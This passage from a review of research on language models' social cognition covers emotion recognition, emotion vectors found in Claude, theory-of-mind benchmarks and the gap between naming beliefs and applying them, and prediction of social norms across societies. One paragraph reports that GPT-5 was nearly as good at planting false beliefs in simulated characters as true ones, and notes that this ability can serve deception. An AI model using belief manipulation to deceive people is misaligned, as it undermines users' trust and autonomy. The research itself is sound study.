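Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the nine models tested, also judged the replies. It came third in Chinese and seventh in English, so it didn't obviously favour itself. Psychologists wrote its instructions, which were to mark down stock phrases and English replies of more than 300 words. These rules put a model that writes long, structured answers at a disadvantage. On a sample of replies, Gemini's choices agreed reasonably well with those of three psychologists, with a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 did slightly better as a judge, at 0.67, but was worse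 at assessing naturalness. The ratings therefore reflect what counsellors consider a good reply more than what people in distress want to hear.

Lv and colleagues attribute the split to preference training. They argue that it rewards safe, formulaic sympathy, so that a model learns to sound empathic without connecting its reply to what it has recognised. Their study can't test this, because it compared nine finished models that differ in size, data and every stage of training, and none was tested before and after preference training. The other chat models presumably had some form of preference training too, including Kimi K2 and Doubao, which did well in dialogue. Lv and colleagues themselves suggest that Kimi K2 may have learned its empathic manner during fine-tuning. If fine-tuning can produce both results, the outcome depends on which replies it rewards.

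A simpler possibility is that GPT-5 can write the kind of reply the judge prefers but doesn't do so by default. An easy test would be to ask it for a short answer without lists.

### Norms for showing emotion

How much people show of what they feel varies between cultures. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with an existing survey of 598 European Americans and Latin Americans. The participants had rated, from 1 to 6, how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. The emotions included socially engaging ones, which tie people together, such as friendliness and guilt, and disengaging ones, which assert the individual, such as pride and anger. Latin Americans said they would express the engaging emotions more strongly than European Americans did, and the disengaging ones less strongly.

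The researchers told each model to answer as either a European American or a Latin American. All six models rated the engaging emotions higher for both groups. This matched the Latin American pattern but reversed the European American one, although the models' training data contains far more American material. When the researchers made the models choose between pairs of emotions, only Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to the European American pattern.

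These norms describe what people show, but a listener needs to know them to infer what people feel. A model that expects Americans to express friendliness much more than frustration might mistake ordinary frustration for a serious quarrel. Bhattacharyya and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

The models first answered for Latin Americans in Spanish, as in the human survey. To test the effect of language, the researchers repeated these prompts in English, and all six models came closer to the human results. The researchers suggest that the models have learned more about Latin Americans from English text than from Spanish text. It may also be possible that the models use the six-point scale differently in Spanish. Most of the improvement was in comparisons between the two groups, which had originally set Spanish answers against English ones. Asking everything in English would remove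 that mismatch, even if the models' cultural knowledge were the same in both languages.

The models' answers were also under-dispersed. To measure this, the researchers calculated the effective number of points on the scale that each set of answers used:

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of answers at point *i*. If every answer is the same, N is 1. If half the answers are 5 and half are 6, it is 2, and if the answers are spread evenly over the whole scale, it is 6. For European Americans, N was 4.9 for people and averaged 2.8 for the models. For Mexicans and Chileans, it was 5.3 for people and about 3.3 for the models. Making the models' word choice more random had little effect on most of them. It did make Qwen 3's answers more varied, but they also moved further from the human pattern.

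The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the human answers came from hundreds of people with different lives, while each model answered 190 times as the same unspecified "European American". A person who answered the same question 190 times would also repeat many answers.

### Emotion inside the model

Test scores don't show how a model arrives at an answer, so some researchers look at its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result is a pattern of activation characteristic of that emotion, which they call an emotion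 vector.

Claude's emotion vectors are arranged much as people arrange emotions. They differ mainly along a line from unpleasant to pleasant, and an emotion's position on that line correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found the same arrangement in two small open-weight models, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83, so it is not unique to Claude.

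This resemblance is weak evidence of understanding, because much simpler methods can find emotion in text. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear with. He averaged the vectors for each story, ignoring word order. The stories came from a similar set, in which the writer again had to avoid naming the emotion. This method picked the right emotion from twelve options 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Stories about grief share vocabulary even if none of them contains the word "grief". So when researchers can read an emotion from a model's activations, the activations may reflect only the story's vocabulary.

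Other experiments are harder to explain in this way. In one, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a message from a cheerful user who has taken Tylenol, is no longer in pain, and wants more. When they changed only the dose, from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active. The model had evidently taken account of what the dose meant, but it was responding to the danger rather than to the user's cheerful mood.

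The researchers also compared activity at the end of the user's message with activity just before the model's reply. Across eight messages, the two were almost unrelated (correlation 0.11). Activity just before the reply better predicted the reply's emotional content, and the "loving" vector rose at that point in every case, even when the user was complaining about the model. So Claude seems to represent the user's emotion separately from the one its own reply will express. If GPT-5 works similarly, it could read a user's feelings correctly and still prepare an unsuitable answer, as it seems to have done in FACET.

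To test whether such patterns affect what a model does, researchers add them to its activations, a method called steering. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), steering made a model express the intended emotion in 91% of test cases, but this result concerns expression rather than recognition. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) is closer to a test of recognition. Its steering changed which emotion a model identified in a text while preserving the text's meaning, so the patterns contribute to the model's judgement. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) interprets the evidence from Claude as concerning emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions, and Sofroniew and colleagues likewise say that it does not imply any subjective experience. The evidence also does not imply that a model is right about a given person, since it can have a sound concept of resentment and still be wrong about whether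 that person feels it.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked in Claude's activations for signs of emotions that a speaker hides. They trained a classifier on activations from invented dialogues, and it picked the hidden emotion from fifteen options 76% of the time, compared with 7% by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the strongest signal had little discernible emotional content, so the classifier had probably learned peculiarities of the invented dialogues.

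## Tracking what other people know and using it

If Mark hasn't heard about the client's request, Ines has to reason from what he knows rather than from everything she knows. Current language models are good at identifying what someone in Mark's position knows, but less reliable at using that to predict what he will do.

### The false-belief test

Psychologists devised a test of this ability for children in the 1980s. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the marble is there. Her belief has to be false, because otherwise a child could answer correctly just by saying where the marble is.

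In 2023, researchers began to argue over whether language models pass false-belief tests. As *ToMBench* (2024) recounts, Michal Kosinski found that GPT models did remarkably well on them, which suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in the models spontaneously. Tomer Ullman then showed that trivial changes to the tasks could make models fail. For example, if Anne's box is made of glass, Sally sees the marble as soon as she returns, but a model that has only learned how these stories usually end will still predict that she looks in the basket. *FANToM* (2023) cites Ullman's result as a sign that models did not reason robustly about beliefs. Others compared the models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it.

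In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues tested models alongside people. Riemer and colleagues count this among several studies that credited models with human-level theory of mind. They object that these studies all relied on questions about a situation and did not test whether a model would act on its own answers.

### One story, three questions

Later tests therefore distinguish two abilities. Explicit theory of mind is naming a mental state, such as what Sally believes. Applied theory of mind is using that mental state to predict or judge what somebody does. The difference between them is the explicit-to-applied gap:

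gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

A gap near zero can mean that a model is good at both or bad at both, so the two scores have to appear alongside it.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) introduced 1,147 two-sentence stories to measure this gap. In one, a shopper called Mary takes a sealed can of mouldy Pringles to the supermarket checkout. Each story is followed by three questions with two possible answers each.

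1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? No, because she can't see into the can.
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? She will pay.
3. Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? Yes, because she had no way of knowing.

The first question is explicit and the other two are applied. The stories never mention what Mary sees or thinks, so the model has to infer it from ordinary facts about cans and shops. The table shows five of the 21 models. The gap uses the average of the two applied scores.

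| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% | 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% | 46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% | 28 |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% | 24 |

Guessing would score 50%, so a model that scores 15% on judgement is making the same mistake repeatedly. It seems to judge Mary using facts from the story that she could not have known. In another story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. Reasoning step by step, GPT-4o noted the snake, concluded that the neighbour would put safety first, and predicted a call to animal control. Its reasoning did not address how the neighbour could have known about the snake.

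The word "reasonable" might partly explain the low scores, since buying mouldy chips is a bad idea whatever the buyer knows. But when Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three models, none scored above 30%. Models predicted behaviour better in stories about health products than about other subjects, perhaps because safety training has made them more sensitive to medical topics.

### Missing capacity or unused competence

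A model with a large gap may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to an action (the missing-capacity explanation), or it may have that reasoning but fail to use it unless something prompts it to (the unused-competence explanation). Missing capacity would call for better models, and unused competence would call for better ways of using existing ones.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, looked for evidence by giving three small open models various kinds of help on four tests. On SimpleToM, one kind of help was to repeat the mental-state question and the model's own answer before asking about behaviour or judgement. Another was to train a small set of added weights before each test question, for three steps, on an answered question from the same family of scenarios, resetting the weights each time.

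| Model | Mental state, no help | Behaviour, no help | Behaviour, reminder | Behaviour, reminder and retraining | Judgement, no help | Judgement, reminder | Judgement, reminder and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 28.9% | 63.2% | 69.7% | 26.2% | 34.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.4% | 50.7% | 62.0% | 66.4% | 74.0% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 100% | 69.6% | 74.8% | 77.3% | 3.1% | 17.6% | 18.7% |

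Without help, Llama recognised almost every mental state but got most of the applied questions wrong, a gap of 72 points. Its overall score of 51.5% looks like guessing only because it combines these results. The reminder more than doubled its score on predicting behaviour, and retraining added a little more. Larger models benefit from reminders too. In Gu and colleagues' tests, a reminder raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgement. Simply telling models to consider everyone's mental state helped much less.

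These recoveries suggest that the model has the competence but doesn't use it, because the reminder contains only what the model had already worked out. Even a reminder without the answer can help. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text, on 200 SimpleToM behaviour questions. Jev got 65% right without help and 80.5% when it was also shown the related question about awareness, without any answer. Adding its own answer to that question raised the score to 88.5%. Adding the opposite answer lowered it to 75.5%, which was still better than with no help. Much of the benefit therefore came from raising the question of what the person knew. However, on a larger set that included these questions, the awareness question alone helped only one of four other models of this type.

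Recovery doesn't prove that a model already had the competence, because an answered example can teach it something new, or at least which kind of answer the test rewards. In every SimpleToM story the main character is unaware, so one example is enough to suggest that the right choice is always what an unaware person would do. Llama's results fit this explanation. When the researchers put an answered example in the prompt instead of retraining the model, its behaviour score rose to 66%, but its judgement score fell from 26% to 14%. If the example had taught the model why Mary pays, its judgements of whether paying was reasonable should also have improved.

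The test's fixed answers also cast some doubt on the near-perfect recognition scores. The correct answer to the first question is always "no", and the correct answer to the third is always "reasonable". A model biased towards negative answers would do very well on the first and very badly on the third, which is the pattern GPT-oss shows. This bias can't explain the errors in predicting behaviour, where both options are actions, but it could inflate the gap. The scoring method could inflate it too. Saxena and colleagues took whichever answer Llama gave the highest probability, whereas Gu and colleagues had it write the letter of its choice and found a gap of about 42 points, not 72, for the same model on the same stories.

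The models may still lack the ability itself, and the best evidence for this comes from beliefs that change over time. DynToM follows two characters through five scenes. In one item, Henry, a business analyst at a hotel, becomes suspicious of some guests, learns that they are on a scavenger hunt, then hears about thefts by staff and catches an employee altering the inventory. The model has to choose which of seven or eight options describes how his belief changed. Without help, the three models scored between 13% and 36% on the whole test, where guessing would give about 14%. The most effective help raised Llama from 20% to 33%, but GPT-oss never got above 15%.

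Recognition was poor here too, at 17% to 31%, so these models often failed to identify the mental state they needed to apply. Saxena and colleagues then gave them a table of the correct mental states in each scene. Qwen reached 42%, while Llama and GPT-oss stayed at 22% and 14.5%. If the models had the ability and merely failed to use it, the table should have raised their scores more. But another form of help might still work, and results from models of this size are weak evidence about the largest ones. Saxena and colleagues leave the question open.

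### Scores of models released in 2026

GPT-5 is the newest model for which Gu and colleagues give separate scores on the three SimpleToM questions. Chung and colleagues tested two models from 2026 on a subset of SimpleToM and report overall scores of 49.7% for GPT-5.6-Luna and 67.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the same study, the much older and smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.3%. Newer models evidently don't always do better on this test, at least when they have to reply with only an option's label. Without separate scores, we can't tell which questions GPT-5.6-Luna got wrong.

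Hi-ToM, another of Saxena and colleagues' four tests, covers beliefs about beliefs. Their three small models scored 33% to 43% when told to reason step by step. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, gave the test to four recent large models with a similar instruction. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 80%, Gemini 3 Flash scored 71% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 63%.

This is a large improvement, but many of the questions are easier than they look. For example, a question might ask where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched the cake's last move together, the answer is where it went. You et al. therefore count how many different events a reader needs to settle every layer of a question. Only 2.5% of Hi-ToM's four-layer questions need four different events. In 85% of them, the right answer is also the answer to a shorter question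 or the place where the object really is.

The HopToM test requires a separate event for every layer of belief. When the four models answered directly, they averaged 73.5% on questions about one person's belief and 20% on questions with four layers. GPT-6 Sol fell from 92% to 32.5%. With extended reasoning, the four-layer average was 60.5%. It rose to 83% when the models only had to write down who had seen what, and a short program worked out the answer from their notes.

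Office situations rarely involve four layers, but they often involve two. For example, Ines may well wonder whether Mark thinks she is ignoring him. On two-layer questions, the four models scored between 58% and 68%, even with step-by-step reasoning. The stories are deliberately intricate, so these scores probably understate how well the models would handle a simple misunderstanding between two colleagues.

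### Changing what someone believes

A person who understands another's beliefs can also try to change them. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave the model Anne's role in the false-belief test. Its goal might be to make Liam believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it isn't. The model could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but it couldn't talk to them. One solution is to let Liam watch the clock go into the cupboard, send him out of the room, and then remove the clock.

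Each task also had a version in which the model read a finished story and answered questions about who believed what. The table shows what share of the 440 false-belief tasks each model passed in each version.

| Model | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0% |
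| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

Gemini was the best at answering questions but far behind GPT-5 at acting, so question scores would have been a poor guide to how well the models acted. GPT-5 was also an exception to the usual pattern that acting is harder than answering questions. It failed the questions on 102 tasks but acted successfully on 74 of them. Slater and colleagues can't explain this, though they suggest that training as an agent may have prepared GPT-5 better for tasks that require acting.

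Forty people attempted the same tasks with a click-and-drag display. They did better than every model except GPT-5, although their lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not statistically significant. Their success also varied less between settings, such as a hospital and a wedding, than the models' did. The researchers take this as a hint that the models rely more on verbal associations. But each setting had only 88 false-belief tasks, so the differences could partly be due to chance.

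This ability can be used to deceive. Models and people were both better at producing true beliefs in the characters than false ones, which Slater and colleagues find mildly reassuring, but the difference was much smaller for GPT-5. The characters were also easy to manage because, unlike Mark, they went wherever they were sent and wanted nothing for themselves.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

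Riemer and colleagues draw a related distinction between literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, and functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent. By this definition, SimpleToM's applied question about whether Mary will pay is still literal, because the model only has to predict what she will do.

Their simplest experiment was 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. If the move is rock, a player should soon notice and keep playing paper. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The researchers measured adaptation by regret, which is how far a player falls short of the best possible result:

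regret per round = (1/T) × Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

where T is the number of rounds, r*ₜ is the reward for the best move in round *t*, and rₜ is the reward the player got. Perfect play has a regret of 0, and random play averages 1.

Llama 2 70B predicted its opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.97, little better than playing at random. Had it played the best reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been about 0.05. Random play makes no sense against an opponent that never varies, though it is the textbook strategy against an unknown one. The newer Llama 3 70B had a regret of 0.24 when the prompt told it the opponent's actual move. A simple program that learned by trial and error, without being told the move, had a regret of 0.08.

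A model can also choose good moves without predicting its opponent well. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of 0.07 while correctly predicting 64% of its opponent's moves. But when the opponent's moves depended on the model's, the model's regret rose to 0.91. These models are old by 2026 standards, and GPT-5's success in Slater and colleagues' tasks suggests that newer ones are better at acting on beliefs. It is less clear whether they adapt equally well to a partner with its own aims, especially a human partner, who is also forming beliefs about the model.

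### Do people apply what they know?

People often fail at this too. Ines may know that Mark hasn't heard about the client and still read his message as stubbornness. Saxena and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Ian Apperly on people with certain clinical conditions, who can say what others believe but have trouble using it to predict what they will do. Both people and machines can therefore have a gap between stating what someone believes and using it, and this gap doesn't show that the explicit knowledge is fake.

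People also struggle with long chains of belief. In You and colleagues' small study, they answered only 6.7% of the true four-layer questions correctly, compared with 41.7% of the versions that allowed a shortcut. All four models scored higher than people on the true four-layer questions, even when answering directly. But the people could not reread the stories, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well people reason.

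The reply is less convincing for the story of Mary and her chips. People tend to lose track when a situation becomes complicated or they stop paying attention, but this story has only two sentences and one hidden fact, so there is hardly anything to remember. Gu and colleagues found that people were more consistent than models across its three questions. GPT-5 could almost always say that Mary didn't know the hidden fact, yet it judged her purchase wrongly more often than not.

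## Predicting what people will accept

Ines can ask Mark what is bothering him in front of their manager only if the people around her consider it appropriate. Language models estimate the average American's view of everyday behaviour very accurately. They are much worse at distinguishing what different societies consider appropriate, and they predict harsher reactions to rule-breaking than people do.

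### Everyday behaviour in the United States

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* paired each of 37 behaviours, such as flirting, reading and talking on the phone, with each of 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. In 2025, the researchers told four models to imagine that a number of Americans had rated a scenario and to estimate the average rating to two decimals. They asked each model five times and averaged its estimates.

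They then calculated the mean absolute error:

mean error = (1/n) × Σ |xᵢ − mᵢ|

where n is the number of scenarios, mᵢ is the average human rating of scenario *i*, and xᵢ is the model's estimate of it. For a human participant, xᵢ is that person's own rating. People could answer only in whole numbers, so the researchers also repeated the comparison with the models limited to whole numbers.

| Model | Mean error | People it outperformed | People it outperformed, whole numbers |
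|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5's estimates had the highest correlation with the human averages but a larger mean error than GPT-4.5's. GPT-5 was slightly better at judging which behaviours people find more acceptable, but slightly worse at estimating how acceptable they find each one.

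Some individual errors were large. People rated reading in church 6.4 on average, presumably because they thought of hymn books and scripture, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7. People rated mumbling at the movies 4.0, perhaps because it is the least disturbing way to talk there, but all four models put it between 1 and 2. The models tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60, so asking a second model is only a partial check on the first.

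### Why an average beats most individuals

Participants said how appropriate they themselves found the behaviour, while the models predicted what people would say. The researchers argue that the comparison is still meaningful, because someone who calls a behaviour inappropriate is mostly reporting a shared standard rather than a private taste. This is plausible for belching at a job interview but less so for bringing a dog into a bar, where people may know that opinions differ and give their own anyway. The researchers list the difference in tasks as a limitation.

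In *LLM knowledge of social norms*, Häggström (2025) described the test as "rigged in favor of humans" because what people typically say defines the right answers. The test does favor people as a group, but not individuals, who lose points whenever they disagree with the average.

This gives a large advantage to a system that tries to predict the average rating. In an invented example, five people rate three scenarios, and the system's estimate of each average is off by half a point.

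| | Eating on a bus | Singing in the park | Using a laptop in a bar | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 7 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 4 | 9 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Chloe | 5 | 4 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Dev | 6 | 8 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Eva | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1.3 |
| Average rating | 5 | 7 | 5 | |
| System | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The system beats all five people even though it gets none of the averages exactly right. Ana matches the average exactly on singing and laptops, but her dislike of eating on buses puts her three points off on that question. The system can beat everyone without knowing about Ana's dislike or Eva's tolerance. If it used the same numbers to predict what each person would say, it would be wrong by 1.6 points on average.

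The real ratings left about as much room. The typical scenario's average had a standard error of 0.32. With about 40 ratings per scenario, this implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a typical rating was probably around 1.6 points from the average. GPT-4.5's mean error was less than half that. The result is still impressive, because the model had to estimate 555 averages it hadn't been given, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.5 understands norms better than every participant.

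The choice of comparison can reverse a result. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had five models and three people grade the same answers in Indian languages. On whether an answer fulfilled its task, the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.42 with a single human rater's scores, below the 0.47 between two human raters. The same model scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the average of all three raters, which would make the models look better than people.

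A fairer test gives people and models the same questions. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) did this in *Empirically evaluating commonsense intelligence in large language models with large-scale human judgments*, using 4,407 statements such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up." They asked 2,046 people and 34 models whether they agreed with a statement and whether most other people would. One score measured how often a respondent's own view matched the majority's, and another measured how often the respondent correctly predicted the majority's view. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two, so a respondent had to do well on both to score highly.

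The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, ranked above 64.5% of the people, and 24 of the 34 models ranked below the median person. So models don't always outrank nearly everyone when people and models do the same task. But these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the statements concern common sense in general, so current models may not do as badly on norms.

It is often enough to know what most people would accept. Someone deciding whether to take a phone call on a bus doesn't know the other passengers, so they have nothing better to go on. But Ines knows Mark, and she needs to know what he in particular would mind.

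### Differences between societies

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested whether models can predict how norms differ around the world. The human ratings came from a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, which Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) had published in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. Participants rated 150 scenarios (15 behaviours in each of 10 situations) on a six-point scale from −2.5 to +2.5. Four models estimated the average rating of each scenario in each society.

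A model can misjudge the pattern of differences between societies or the size of those differences. Suppose the average ratings of kissing in a park are −1, 0 and +1 in three societies. A model that estimates −0.5, 0 and +0.5 puts the societies in the correct order and spaces them evenly, but it predicts differences half their actual size. If it estimates +1, 0 and −1 instead, the differences are the right size but the order is reversed.

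The researchers measured the amount of variation with the same ratio of standard deviations as Ziaei, but across societies instead of individuals. They measured the pattern by the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages across societies. They calculated both for each scenario and averaged the results. The table also shows how well each model ranked the 150 scenarios within a single society.

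| Model | Variation between societies (1 = as in the survey) | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

All four models predicted less than half the variation in the survey, and they were poor at identifying which societies are stricter about a given behaviour. Correcting for sampling noise in the survey only raised the ratios of predicted to observed variation to between 0.47 and 0.54, and the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40.

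A model could achieve the high correlations within societies with little knowledge of any particular culture. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* points out that cultures mostly agree on which behaviours are suitable, so a model could give the same 150 answers for every country and still do well in most of them.

Exaggerating the differences that the models predict between societies would make their estimates worse. A forecaster who knows little about a society should guess close to the world average. Squared error is lowest when the spread of the guesses, as a share of the real spread, equals the correlation between the guesses and the real values. With correlations of about 0.25, the models' estimates should vary about a quarter as much as the survey averages, but they already vary almost twice that much. The models need better information about which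 societies differ, or a prompt that draws out what they already know. Eriksson and colleagues say their analyses can't distinguish missing knowledge from knowledge that the prompt failed to elicit.

The models predicted differences between societies better for some behaviours than for others. GPT-5's average correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The survey also asked what someone who disapproved of each behaviour would consider its main problem. The more often people answered that it was vulgar, the better the models' predictions were. People may write more about where couples can kiss in public than about where they can read a newspaper, which would have given the models more text to learn from. This explanation is tentative because there were only 15 behaviours.

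The researchers had asked about every society in English. For 16 societies and 30 scenarios, they repeated the questions in the language of the original survey.

| Model | Variation, English | Variation, local language | Correlation, English | Correlation, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
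| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Using local languages made the models differentiate more between societies, but not much more accurately. The variation between societies in Claude's ratings doubled, while its average error within a society fell by only 0.02 points. Changing the language may also change how a model uses the rating scale, which would create differences between countries that have nothing to do with their norms. Algeria and Saudi Arabia allow a cleaner test because both used the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the differences between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

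When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth to its estimates for Australia. But these default answers weren't especially close to Americans' actual survey answers, with the United States ranking between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies on that comparison. The models seem to default to a slightly inaccurate picture of the United States. A similar bias may affect their estimates of moral values. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others.

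The researchers also tested whether the models could predict how norms change. For 26 societies, they could compare the survey with one from about twenty years earlier, and they asked the models to estimate the results of both. Gemini correctly predicted whether a behaviour had become more or less acceptable for 65% of the scenarios. The other three models were right for 46% to 52%, which is less than the 56% they would have got by always answering "more acceptable".

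The survey participants don't represent their countries well, since about 70% were students and the average age was 28. But this probably doesn't explain the weak correlations. When the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students and compared its estimates with the students' ratings, the correlation was 0.30, against 0.28 when they asked about people in general.

Eriksson and colleagues also repeated the comparison with individuals. On average across societies, the models came closer to the average rating than 46% to 82% of respondents did, depending on the model. In individual societies, the figure ranged from 2% to 99%. Trying to predict the average therefore doesn't guarantee beating most people, because a model's estimate of the average can be far off. The models rated behaviour as less acceptable than respondents did, by 0.2 to 0.6 points overall, and exaggerated the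 differences between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour within a society.

### Reactions to broken rules

People who know that a behaviour is inappropriate may still disagree about what should happen next. Suppose a coworker takes credit for someone else's work. A friend may talk to him about it, a colleague may complain about him over lunch, and a stranger who overhears the story will probably do nothing. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, call such expectations metanorms, or norms about how to enforce other norms.

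The NormReact dataset contains 450 short descriptions of broken norms, adapted from situations posted on Reddit. Each of the 871 American raters judged three scenarios. They said what the person who broke the norm would feel and how three kinds of observer would react: family and close friends, more distant contacts such as coworkers, and strangers. They chose from eight emotions and eight actions, including doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person and informing an authority. They separately rated what observers would do (a descriptive expectation) and what observers should do (an injunctive one).

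People expected family and close friends to do nothing 22% of the time, more distant contacts 38% and strangers 60%. They expected confrontation from these groups 35%, 12.5% and 8% of the time, respectively. People expected gossip but did not approve of it.

The researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus and three smaller open models. The models predicted too much gossip and verbal confrontation. The three large models and one of the small ones shifted towards inaction for strangers, matching part of the human pattern. But when asked what observers should do instead of what they would do, the models moved from gossip to confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

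The models also predicted emotions that were too harsh. The three large models overestimated how often distant contacts and strangers would feel contempt, by up to 18%, and the small models overestimated anger and disgust. All the models underestimated how often observers would feel shame or guilt themselves. People expected these feelings in about 19% of cases among family and close friends, while the models predicted them in 4% to 11%. A sister may well be ashamed of what her brother has done, which could lead her to apologise for him or talk to him quietly instead of condemning him.

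The models made different errors in predicting strangers' reactions. Llama 4 Scout found 96% of the cases in which people expected condemnation, but 31% of its predictions of condemnation were wrong. Claude found 73% of the cases, and only 20% of its predictions of condemnation were wrong. Llama would therefore give users more false warnings, and Claude would more often fail to warn them.

### How far the NormReact results can be trusted

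Agreement among raters was moderate, and some scenarios had only three raters, so one person changing their mind could reverse the majority. A model's "error" on a single scenario may therefore be a reasonable opinion. The overall percentages are more reliable because they combine about 2,600 sets of answers.

The models' answers also varied less than people's, clustering in the middle of the scale for the strength of an emotion. This is probably partly because the models weren't told to answer as any particular person. Asking the question differently might recover more of the variation. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) reports that models reproduce the range of human responses better when researchers ask them for standard deviations and the share of people who would give each answer. But reduced variation alone wouldn't make the models' predictions harsher on average.

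All the raters were American, and views on how to enforce norms differ between countries. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, based on 22,863 people, found that gossip is more acceptable in countries where people consider physical confrontation and ostracism less appropriate. A model that overestimates how acceptable Americans find gossip might therefore be more accurate elsewhere.

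The raters may also have been wrong about what people do. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020), 257 Dutch participants reported norm violations over two weeks. They told someone else about the offender in 44% of cases, confronted the offender in 35% and avoided them in 35%. These rates make predicting a lot of gossip seem more reasonable. However, participants reported incidents that they themselves considered wrong, and many had been the victims, which would make them more likely to react.

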